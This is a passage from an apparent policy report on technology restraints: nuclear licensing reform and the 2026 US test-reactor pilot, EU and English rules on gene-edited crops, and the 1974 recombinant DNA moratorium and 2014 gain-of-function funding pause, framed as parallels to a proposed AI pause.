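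Companies can apply under Part 53 or the older rules. The older rules mostly prescribe what a plant must contain, while Part 53 is performance-based. The applicant proposes risk measures and targets, then demonstrates that the plant's design and operation protect the public. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, sets out the details. The risk analysis also determines which equipment counts as important to safety and shapes the emergency and security plans. A company can propose fewer operators if its analysis supports that, and it can load fuel at the factory if the reactor cannot start up during transport. NEI Magazine reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and applications to cost perhaps half as much.

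This seems a clear improvement in principle, because requiring backup pumps does not make a reactor safer if it needs no pumps. But Part 53 also gives more weight to the same kind of risk estimate that leaves out design errors and events the analysts did not list, and it applies these estimates to the designs with the least operating experience. An extra barrier of the kind the older rules required can look wasteful in a risk analysis but still protect against events the analysis did not cover.

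It is also unclear how much Part 53 will speed up reviews. Judging by the length of their reviews, the Texas and Tennessee applications were apparently both submitted before it took effect, and the NRC completed each review in a year and a half or less.

### Rules rewritten for a deadline

The rush began on 23 May 2025, when Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. The order on the NRC requires the agency to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and to completely revise its regulations, also within 18 months, while cutting staff. It also makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission. After Fukushima, by contrast, Japan took its regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

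The NRC was also told to reconsider the ALARA principle, which requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and not just below the legal limit. The principle rests on the assumption that every dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Trump's order rejects that assumption as unscientific. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits (Jennifer McDermott, Associated Press, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). Operators would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached the limit. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity and does not lower safety standards.

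The limit for a nuclear worker is 50 millisieverts a year, but workers at American plants who receive a measurable dose average about 1. Radiation specialists usually assume that 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. On that assumption, thirty years at the average dose would add roughly 0.15 points, and thirty years at the limit would add roughly 7.5. If doses stay near where they are, dropping ALARA, the requirement to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable", will do little harm. The danger is that doses will rise in new plants with thinner shielding, where dropping the rule saves the most money.

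Part 53 shows how the two kinds of reform have become mixed. The 2024 draft would have required operators to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, but the NRC removed this requirement from the final version.

The second order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), went further by creating a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories. Its goal was for at least three new reactors to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The Energy Department would approve them, on the grounds that reactors that sell no electricity count as research. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting and that the department had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews.

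The Energy Department then rewrote the internal orders that govern its reactors, cutting more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public, which learned of them from Brumfiel's report in January 2026. The department published them a month later.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Orders for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | As low as reasonably achievable | Below the legal limit |
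| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order, 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | 59-page manual | 25-page order |
| Discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies | Best available technology | No such requirement |

The security cuts removed detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. The department also raised the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation, and it exempted the new reactors from environmental review.

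Page counts are a poor measure of safety, and there is a reasonable case for shorter rules. A small test reactor holds a tiny fraction of the radioactive material in a plant like Vogtle, so an accident could do much less damage. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agrees that ALARA is worth reconsidering because regulators have often applied it too strictly. But she called the changes "very clearly a loosening" that the public should have had a chance to discuss. Edwin Lyman, a long-standing critic of the industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, worries about theft because several designs use uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary reactors.

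Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, doubted that the cuts would save time, because detailed rules tell a company how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said a company that follows the looser wording on sewers could break the Clean Water Act, which has not changed. Campbell did expect ending ALARA to bring some savings by allowing thinner concrete and longer shifts. The department says safety remains its top priority.

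### What the pilot achieved

The companies met the 4 July deadline. The Energy Department reported in *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026) that four new reactors had gone critical by then, meaning that each had sustained a chain reaction. A fifth followed in August.

| Reactor | Company | First critical in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | By 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
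| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | By 18 June | State-run site in Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Groves | Oklo | August | Private land in Texas |

This was faster than most outsiders expected. Huff had pointed out that research reactors usually take at least two years to build, and Oklo's Groves went critical less than a year after groundbreaking, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). The result is less impressive on a strict reading of Trump's order, which called for three reactors outside the national laboratories. Only Ward 250 qualified by the deadline. Unity also belonged to a follow-on programme, as the Department of Energy (2026) acknowledged when announcing the test.

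At least three of the tests, those of Mark-0, Unity and Aalo-X, were at zero power, meaning that the chain reaction ran at such a low level that it produced almost no heat. Such a test is a necessary step, and it confirms that the designers calculated the core's behaviour correctly. It does not test passive cooling, because a core that has never run at power has almost no leftover heat to remove. The Energy Department therefore overstated the result when it wrote that the Mark-0 test had confirmed that the reactor could operate safely.

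The harder tests come next. The Energy Department is reviewing the Mark-1, an electricity-producing version of Antares's reactor, according to Sonal Patel in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (2026), and expects the first electricity from such reactors in 2027.

The looser standards may also spread beyond the test sites. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from the Energy and War Departments when they apply for commercial licences, as Patel reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026). Reusing good test data is sensible, but Trump's order also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed. The version the NRC proposed in April would at least require applicants to show how the earlier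 approval satisfies the commission's own regulations. Much depends on how closely NRC staff check this while working under an 18-month limit.

### Whether the slump made reactors safer

The accident at Three Mile Island did more for passive safety than the slump in reactor orders that followed. Operators had misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, so designers looked for reactors that would cool themselves whatever the operators did. Westinghouse began work on the AP600, the AP1000's smaller predecessor, in the 1980s. The slump may have helped a little, because utilities that had lost money on complicated plants asked for simpler ones and manufacturers had time to redesign. The ideas behind the other new reactors predate the slump. Engineers in Idaho generated electricity with a sodium-potassium-cooled reactor in 1951, and coated fuel grains date from around 1960.

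The slump also delayed the use of what engineers had learned. The NRC certified the AP600 in 1999, but nobody ordered one. Congress ended the sodium reactor programme in Idaho in 1994, eight years after its successful shutdown test.

The old reactors kept running because the rules and costs that stopped new construction affected existing plants much less. The United States still has about 92 reactors older than the Vogtle pair. If each has a one in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, the probability that at least one suffers it over the next 30 years is about 13 percent. For the same number of AP1000s, using Westinghouse's estimate, it would be about 0.14 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, since that estimate is optimistic and the old plants gained mobile pumps and generators after Fukushima. But to the extent that restraint kept newer designs from replacing the old reactors, it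 made American nuclear power more dangerous.

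## Gene-edited crops in the European Union and England

The European Union has held back gene-edited crops since July 2018, when its highest court placed them under a 2001 law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that will exempt many of them starting in July 2028. England changed its rules sooner, after leaving the EU. The United States and Japan let companies sell edited food while Europe waited, so their experience gives some idea of what the delay prevented.

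### How editing differs from adding a foreign gene

Breeders have long changed plants' DNA by crossing plants that have useful traits. They also treat seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep the few seedlings that turn out well. Genetic modification in the older sense, called transgenesis, adds a gene from a species the plant could not cross with. Some maize, for example, carries a bacterial gene for an insecticide.

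Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and this change is usually enough to switch a gene off. In a related method, cisgenesis, researchers insert DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing, such as a resistance gene from a wild potato.

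*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) repeats a popular comparison of CRISPR to a scalpel and transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer. The comparison is fair but makes CRISPR sound a little cleaner than it is. Its cutting enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and developers often put foreign DNA into the plant to produce the enzyme, then have to breed that DNA out.

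### The 2018 ruling and what it required

The 2001 law grew out of 1970s caution about recombinant DNA. Its definition of a GMO includes plants bred with radiation or chemicals, but it exempts them because breeders had used those methods for decades without trouble. A French farmers' union and several other groups brought a case about newer ways of causing mutations. On 25 July 2018 the court held that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. It reasoned that these methods let breeders produce new varieties much faster and in greater numbers, and that their risks might resemble those of transgenesis.

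A line of bread wheat treated with chemicals typically carries about 5,000 mutations in its protein-coding DNA alone, yet a breeder can sell its descendants without any GMO assessment. Under the ruling, a wheat plant with one edited DNA letter needed the full GMO procedure. Its developer had to assess the risks and obtain consent for each field trial. To sell it, the developer also needed an EU authorisation, a laboratory test that could identify the plant, a plan for monitoring its effects, and labels at every stage up to retail sale. National governments could still ban farmers from growing it.

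The laboratory test was sometimes impossible to provide, because an edited plant can have the same DNA sequence as one that mutated naturally. In those cases, officials could enforce the law only through paperwork, which a dishonest importer could falsify.

The ruling discouraged investment, though by how much is unclear. In a survey by Euroseeds, the seed industry's lobby, about 40 percent of small companies and a third of large ones said they had stopped or reduced their work on the new techniques. These companies wanted the law changed, so they had a reason to stress the damage. The decline in field trials is even weaker evidence against the ruling, because it came earlier. Developers notified about a hundred trials of GM plants in the EU in 2009 but only around ten a year by the late 2010s. The ruling extended the existing restraint on GM plants to a new technique.

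Edited crops also faced obstacles besides permission. In May 2024 researchers from the University of Milan planted Italy's first trial of an edited crop, a rice resistant to a fungal disease. Vandals destroyed it the following month.

### Two categories of edited plant

The EU's governments asked the European Commission to study the problem in 2019, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament approved the final version on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the law came into force on 16 July but does not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then. The new rules will start to apply eight days short of ten years after the ruling.

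The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants the law considers equivalent to conventional ones. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), which became the final text, sets out the test. Each insertion or substitution may involve up to 20 nucleotides, while deletions can be any length. A plant may have no more than three such changes in each protein-coding sequence. Longer insertions are allowed if the DNA comes from the breeders' gene pool (the plant's own species and others it can be crossed with) and the insertion does not normally interrupt one of the plant's own genes.

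A plant may have at most 20 changes in total per monoploid genome, or single set of chromosomes. Many plants carry several sets, so the limit for the whole plant is

20 × number of sets

or 40 for maize, 80 for potatoes and 120 for bread wheat. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GMOs, objects that this is a much weaker limit than a flat 20. The difference matters in practice. In 2018 Spanish researchers reported that they had altered up to 35 genes in wheat to reduce its gluten. A flat limit would have excluded that plant from category 1, while a limit of 120 may well admit it.

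The limit also applies only to editing. If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants, the offspring count as category 1 without a new check, even if they inherit more than 20 changes per genome from the two parents combined. The reason is that crossing is considered conventional breeding, but the exemption makes the number look less like a safety limit.

Herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticide excludes a plant from category 1, however small the edit. Farmers who spray tolerant crops carelessly can encourage resistant weeds and end up using more herbicide, and an insecticide inside the plant can harm pollinators.

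| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Those within the limits and without an excluded trait | All other edited plants under the law |
| Check before a trial or sale | Whether the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GMO |
| Label on food | None | GMO |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
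| Organic farming | Banned, but accidental traces are tolerated | Banned |

For a category 1 field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the application. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority must decide within another ten working days, so a developer could have an answer in about 11 weeks. The check is purely technical and does not consider risk, though the developer must show that no foreign DNA remains from the editing process. Category 1 food whose composition has changed significantly also needs a risk assessment under the EU's separate rules on novel food. Governments can use their ordinary emergency powers to withdraw a dangerous product.

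The rules become lighter even in category 2. The amount of safety data will depend on the plant, authorities can waive environmental monitoring, and an authorisation normally becomes permanent at its first renewal.

The law covers only plants. The EU still has no lighter regulatory route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out. Most countries still ban heritable editing of human embryos.

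### Labels and patents

Farmers will know when they buy category 1 seed, because the bag must carry a label and the plant must appear in a public database. Food from these plants needs no label, so shoppers will not know they are buying it. Leaving the food unlabelled makes sense if the plants are equivalent to conventional ones, since bread carries no label when its wheat descends from irradiated seed. But it would make any unexpected harm harder to find. A doctor who suspected that an edited tomato had caused an allergy could not easily establish which variety the patient ate.

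Patents caused at least as much argument as safety. Breeders in Europe have traditionally been free to use one another's varieties to develop new ones, and patents can restrict this. Parliament voted in 2024 to ban all patents on edited plants, but the final law allows them. A category 1 applicant must list any patents on the plant, and a patent holder who applies must state whether it is willing to license them on fair terms. The law does not require anyone to check these statements. The Commission will oversee a voluntary code of conduct, appoint an expert group and, a year after the first products go on sale, study the effects on breeders and farmers.

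That seems a weak answer to a real problem, because a study done after patents are granted cannot easily undo them. Arche Noah, an Austrian seed-saving association, warned that the vote "opens the floodgates to a wave of patents", according to *Review 606*, a bulletin from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch. Patents affect who benefits when a restraint ends, though they are not a safety risk. Large companies could keep working on edited crops abroad during the delay and build up patents that smaller European breeders will now have to license.

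### Does the number of edits track risk?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded in 2020 that small targeted edits pose no hazards beyond those of conventional breeding. In July 2024 it found that conventionally bred plants already contain changes of the types and numbers allowed in category 1, and that the risks are therefore similar. The figures for wheat support this, since 120 edits are few compared with 5,000 random mutations.

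The French food safety agency, ANSES, disagreed in a December 2023 opinion. It found the criteria poorly defined and their scientific basis weak, because the size and number of edits do not determine their effect on the plant. It later recommended assessing edited plants case by case, since an edit could change a plant's nutrients, toxins or tendency to cause allergies, and the plant could pass its new trait to wild relatives.

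Several governments made similar objections in the Council of the European Union. Austria called equivalence under these criteria "just an assumption" and asked for a risk assessment, perhaps a simplified one, for every edited plant. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) also argues that the criteria are inadequate by themselves. Inf'OGM points out that because deletions can be any length, a plant that had lost half its genome would still count as equivalent if it survived. Few such plants would survive, but the example shows that the criteria do not measure biological effect.

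ANSES is right that the number of edits is a poor guide to risk, because one edit could raise the level of a natural toxin while a hundred others could have no effect. But EFSA's argument depends only on the category as a whole being no more dangerous than conventional breeding, which also carries some risk. American breeders released the Lenape potato, a product of ordinary crossing, in 1967 and withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

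The real disagreement is therefore partly about whether the standards for conventional crops are good enough, and partly about whether editing makes unusual combinations of changes much easier. On the second point the critics have a good case. In 2014 Chinese researchers used editing to disable all six copies of a gene that makes bread wheat vulnerable to powdery mildew. Suppose that chemical treatment disables any one copy in one plant in a thousand. The chance of disabling all six at once is

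(1/1,000)⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

so a breeder would never find such a plant in a treated field. However, in 2017 another group produced mildew-resistant wheat by crossing lines with separate chemical mutations. Conventional breeding could reach much the same result, but it needed several generations of crosses.

In 2018 the court also considered how quickly gene editing could produce new varieties, and EFSA's comparison of one plant with another does not address that speed. If breeders release ten times as many new varieties, they will release about ten times as many bad ones unless they test them better.

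EFSA still seems to have the stronger case for most edits, because breeders and seed authorities grow new varieties for years and discard those that behave oddly. But a rule based on the plant's traits would be better. Canada assesses plants with novel traits whether the breeder used editing, transgenesis or radiation. The EU regulates only partly by trait. It keeps edited herbicide-tolerant plants under strict control but lets farmers grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by older methods, even though these sunflowers can cause the same weed problem.

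The new EU rules are better than the old ones, mainly because they require much less of plants that closely resemble conventional ones and no longer depend on impossible laboratory tests. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. This is still one step short of performance-based rules, which would judge plants by the harm they might do.

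### England's faster reform

England began to loosen its rules in 2022, when it let researchers run field trials of many edited plants after giving notice, without full GMO consent. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act followed in March 2023. It defines a precision-bred organism as one whose genetic changes are stable and could have come from traditional breeding. The Act sets no maximum number of edits and, unlike the EU law, has no list of excluded traits. It also covers animals, although the government has applied it to plants first.

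The regulations that made commercial sales possible took effect on 13 November 2025, according to *High Court to hear challenge over changes to regulation* (2026) by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the opponents. Food from these plants needs an authorisation but no label, according to *Regulatory Outlook* by Osborne Clarke, another law firm. The regulations do not apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

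Less than seven months later, Mr Justice Johnson ruled in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026) on a challenge from the campaign group Beyond GM and three individuals. Officials had told the farming minister that the 2023 Act gave no power to require labels. The judge found that the Act's traceability provisions were broad enough to allow such a requirement, according to Farmers Weekly's *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*. The minister had therefore decided against labels on a false understanding of the law, which made the decision legally irrational.

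The judgment did not settle what should happen to the regulations, and the High Court planned a further hearing for November, Case (2026) reported in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*. Meanwhile, the government reconsidered labelling and decided within weeks to keep its policy, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*. The dispute has also complicated food trade talks with the EU. *Farmers Weekly* reports in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* that the government wants an exception so that English research can continue while the EU's old rules still apply.

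England's experience is a small warning against hurrying. England had working rules almost three years before the EU will, but the government made a mistake about its own powers, which put those rules in doubt. The mistake concerned consumers' right to know, and the judgment did not find that edited food was unsafe. England's reform was legally weaker than the EU's, but there is no sign so far that it was more dangerous.

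### What happened where nobody waited

The US Department of Agriculture decided in 2016 that it did not need to regulate a CRISPR-edited mushroom that browned more slowly. It told many other developers the same about their plants, and in 2020 it issued a rule exempting several kinds of edit. A federal court struck that rule down in December 2024, but by then American companies had been selling edited food for almost six years. Calyxt introduced a soybean oil with a healthier mix of fats in 2019, and Pairwise began selling less bitter mustard greens in 2023.

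Japan asks developers of most gene-edited foods to consult the government and notify it before sale. Sanatech Seed went through this process with a tomato that contains several times the usual amount of GABA, a compound that may lower blood pressure. The company gave seedlings to home gardeners in May 2021 and started selling the fruit that September.

Nobody has documented an illness or any environmental damage from these products. This is reassuring but limited evidence of safety, because the products sold in small quantities and refined soybean oil contains hardly any of the protein that causes allergies. No one has systematically followed people who ate the products, so a rare or slow effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

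Transgenic crops provide a much larger test, because American farmers have grown them on a huge scale since 1996. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that eating them was riskier than eating conventional crops. But they found that heavy use of one herbicide on crops engineered to tolerate it had produced resistant weeds, a serious agricultural problem. Most edited plants involve smaller genetic changes, so they are unlikely to be more dangerous to eat, but an edited crop with the same herbicide tolerance would have the same weed problem.

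An error in the United States shows why some checking is still worthwhile. The company Recombinetics had edited cattle so that they would not grow horns, and believed it had made only the intended change. In 2019, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration examined one bull's DNA and found bacterial genes left over from the editing, including some for antibiotic resistance. Nobody was hurt. The EU's requirement to prove that no foreign DNA remains is meant to catch this kind of mistake, and meeting it costs far less than a full GMO assessment.

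The evidence therefore cannot show that the delay made Europeans safer. The delay may have prevented some harm that nobody has detected elsewhere, and it probably kept some edited herbicide-tolerant crops out of European fields. But it also harmed the environment. Potato growers in wet parts of Europe may spray against blight more than ten times in a season. Dutch researchers who gave potatoes resistance genes from wild relatives cut fungicide use by about 80 percent in trials. Those potatoes came from cisgenesis, which the old rules treated like any other genetic modification. If farmers could otherwise have grown such varieties on even part of their land, the delay may have caused more pollution than it prevented.

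### No rush of new crops so far

No plants have been approved under the EU's new law, because developers cannot use the new procedure until July 2028. Before then, the European Commission has to specify what evidence applicants must provide. Its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* plans for public comments on a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and adoption in early 2028. GMWatch says opponents are launching lawsuits in the EU, which could add to the uncertainty.

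In England, researchers have continued their field trials, but the new rules did not quickly bring many products to market. At the end of May, more than six months after the regulations took effect, *Meet your new gene edited food* (Portas, 2026) still reported only that edited food could "soon" be on sale in supermarkets.

Growth in the EU will probably be gradual after 2028 as well. Developing a crop variety commonly takes close to a decade, and editing shortens the process only partly. Official tests of a new variety usually last at least two growing seasons, and European companies must run their field trials under the GMO rules until July 2028. Imports could arrive sooner, since the new law applies equally to them and developers outside the EU already have edited crops on or near the market. Europe Sun mentions drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes.

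In principle, this is one of the better cases for the overhang objection, because a court imposed the restraint while the main input, gene-editing tools, kept improving. Medical researchers and foreign plant scientists developed more precise tools after 2018, and European breeders can start using them without having paid for most of the work. But the commercial backlog seems small, judging by the American market, where developers had fairly easy access for years and still brought few edited foods to shops. Calyxt ran short of money and merged with another company in 2023, and Pairwise licensed its greens to Bayer a year later. If European sales jump after 2028, the most likely source is large companies bringing in seeds they have already developed elsewhere.

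### Whether the wait produced the better rules

Without the 2018 ruling, the EU might have exempted edited plants from its GMO law, as it does irradiated ones, with no public database, seed labels, checks for leftover foreign DNA or special treatment of herbicide tolerance. The ruling made the old law so impractical for edited crops that politicians had to write a new one. In that sense, the restraint led to better rules than an immediate exemption would have.

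It contributed much less to the knowledge behind them. EFSA had already concluded in 2012 that cisgenic plants pose hazards similar to those of conventionally bred ones, and it concluded the same in 2022. The evidence about resistant weeds came largely from the Americas, where farmers had grown herbicide-tolerant crops for two decades. Europe's own restraint, meanwhile, made field experiments harder. The Commission's study was ready in April 2021, less than three years after the ruling. Most of the remaining seven years will have gone on drafting, negotiation and preparation, and on an argument about patents that had little to do with safety.

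## Two deliberate pauses in biology

Europe's rules on edited crops go back to a 1970s dispute about recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining DNA from different organisms and putting it into a cell, usually a bacterium, that copies it. In 1974 leading researchers stopped some of this work until they knew how to do it safely. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. These two pauses are the closest parallels to a proposed AI pause, because the people who stopped the work wanted time to make it safer and meant to resume it.

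### Seven months without the riskiest experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a simpler method had made such work possible for many laboratories, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks.

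In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first type gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second copied DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The letter asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the moratorium as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but much of the field was free to continue.

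The letter had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that could help Germany. Complying was probably easier than it sounds because the field was small and the wait was short.

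In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to lift the moratorium on most experiments and to take stricter precautions with those judged riskier. A few types of experiment, such as work with DNA from very dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

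### Strong laboratories and weak bacteria

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks, filtered air and showers. Biological containment relied on bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. The lowest grade, EK1, was a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had kept since the 1920s and that no longer did well in the gut. EK2 strains were weaker still, and an EK3 strain would also have needed tests on animals and people to confirm its weakness.

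Researchers found the required grades by looking up where their DNA came from. These were some of the requirements for experiments that copied random fragments of an organism's DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4, or P3 with the weakest bacteria | EK2 in P4, EK3 in P3 |

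The requirements were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans, because that DNA seemed more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people.

In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory. A millilitre of culture holds about a billion bacteria, so after a spill of that size at most

10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

of them would do so. A researcher who worked carelessly, or whose air filter failed, still had this second barrier.

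Participants at Asilomar expected somebody to produce such a strain within weeks, but Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama needed more than a year. Their strain needed a chemical absent from the human gut to build its cell wall, and bile and sunlight killed it easily. It exists because of the pause, since nobody had much reason to breed a feeble bacterium before Asilomar made it a condition of going ahead. But the strain was hard to grow, and most researchers returned to ordinary laboratory strains once the rules let them.

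### How the rules loosened

NIH relaxed the guidelines because the evidence changed. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not make the standard laboratory strain cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a randomly copied gene was less likely to do anything in a bacterium than they had thought.

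NIH also tested the feared accident directly. In a P4 laboratory, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that swallowed them did not become infected. Injected bacteria did pass on an infection in a few cases, but they were far less infectious than the virus itself.

NIH relaxed many requirements in January 1979 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary good practice. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee preferred to simplify them but keep them compulsory.

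The framework has lasted half a century. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing it with a policy that would cover all laboratory biohazards, including natural pathogens, and require less paperwork for low-risk work. The public had until 19 October to comment.

This is a good record for a set of rules. They were strict while researchers knew little, and NIH loosened them, without abandoning them, as researchers learned more. They did not prevent all political conflict. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt of about seven months on experiments at Harvard and MIT that required tighter containment. Members of Congress also introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, but none became law, partly because NIH already had a working system.

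### Human insulin and the question of catch-up

Genentech was founded in April 1976, and in September 1978 it announced that it and its academic partners had made human insulin in bacteria. US regulators approved the product in October 1982. Investors were so keen on the new industry that Genentech's shares more than doubled within an hour of their first sale in 1980.

This growth was very fast, but it is hard to call it catch-up growth because the technology had no earlier trend to return to. Biologists had been using the method for about a year when the moratorium began, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that it had no practical application yet. A young and useful technology would probably have grown quickly with or without a seven-month pause.

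Insulin also does not fit the pattern of a backlog released when a restraint ends. The 1974 letter had not asked anyone to defer work on insulin, and Genentech succeeded while the 1976 guidelines still restricted the use of human DNA. Its partners built the insulin genes chemically instead of taking them from human cells, so the strictest requirements did not apply. The rules did slow a rival team from Harvard, which used human material and had to take it to a high-containment laboratory in England, where the experiment failed because of contamination with rat DNA.

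Some inputs did improve in the meantime. Chemists got better at making DNA, and in 1977 two groups published fast ways to read it. Seven months was too short for a large overhang to build up, but researchers might have returned to one if the moratorium had lasted ten years.

### Whether the fear was excessive

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. Such critics argue that scientists alarmed the public about an imaginary danger and then spent years working under needless rules. The record since partly supports them, because nobody has traced an epidemic or a laboratory outbreak to the hazards that worried scientists at Asilomar.

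One disaster did involve engineered bacteria. In 1989 a contaminated food supplement sickened more than 1,500 Americans and killed at least 37. The Japanese company that made it had started using a new engineered strain and reduced its filtering at about the same time, and investigators never settled which change was responsible. Either way, the harm came from an impure product, not escaped bacteria, so the Asilomar precautions would not have prevented it.

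Berg replied to the critics that nobody could have known in 1974 that the risk was small. The letter also won public trust, and scientists who had raised the alarm themselves were more likely to be believed when they later said that the rules could be looser. This seems right, at least for so short a pause. A longer one could have led to deaths. Doctors used to treat children who lacked growth hormone with hormone from the glands of dead people, and some of it carried a fatal brain disease that has killed more than 200 patients worldwide. American doctors stopped using it in 1985 and could switch within months to a version made by engineered bacteria.

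The harm per experiment does not seem to have fallen after the pause, because it was already close to zero. The moratorium probably made the experiments safer in the sense that it added protection against a danger that turned out to be small. The precautions would have been valuable if the danger had been serious.

The critics have a stronger case about misuse. Baltimore told the participants at the start that biological weapons were not on the agenda, and Berg later explained that there was too little time to cover everything. A treaty banning such weapons was about to come into force, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it and sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly starting a programme to make pathogens more dangerous with the new techniques. Laboratory guidelines could hardly have stopped that programme, but the meeting still gave the impression that safety was mainly a matter of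 preventing accidents.

In February 2025, about 300 people met at the same conference centre for the fiftieth anniversary, with biological weapons and AI now on the agenda. They produced separate appeals instead of one agreed set of rules. That was perhaps inevitable, since they had many technologies to discuss and the 1975 meeting had only one.

### A funding pause that overran

The dispute over gain-of-function research began in 2011, when two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012 and resumed a year later. They had planned to stop for 60 days.

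Accidents at government laboratories revived the dispute. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and in July researchers found forgotten smallpox virus in a cold room. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes both incidents. Neither involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the claim that good laboratories could handle any pathogen safely.

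On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue as exceptions.

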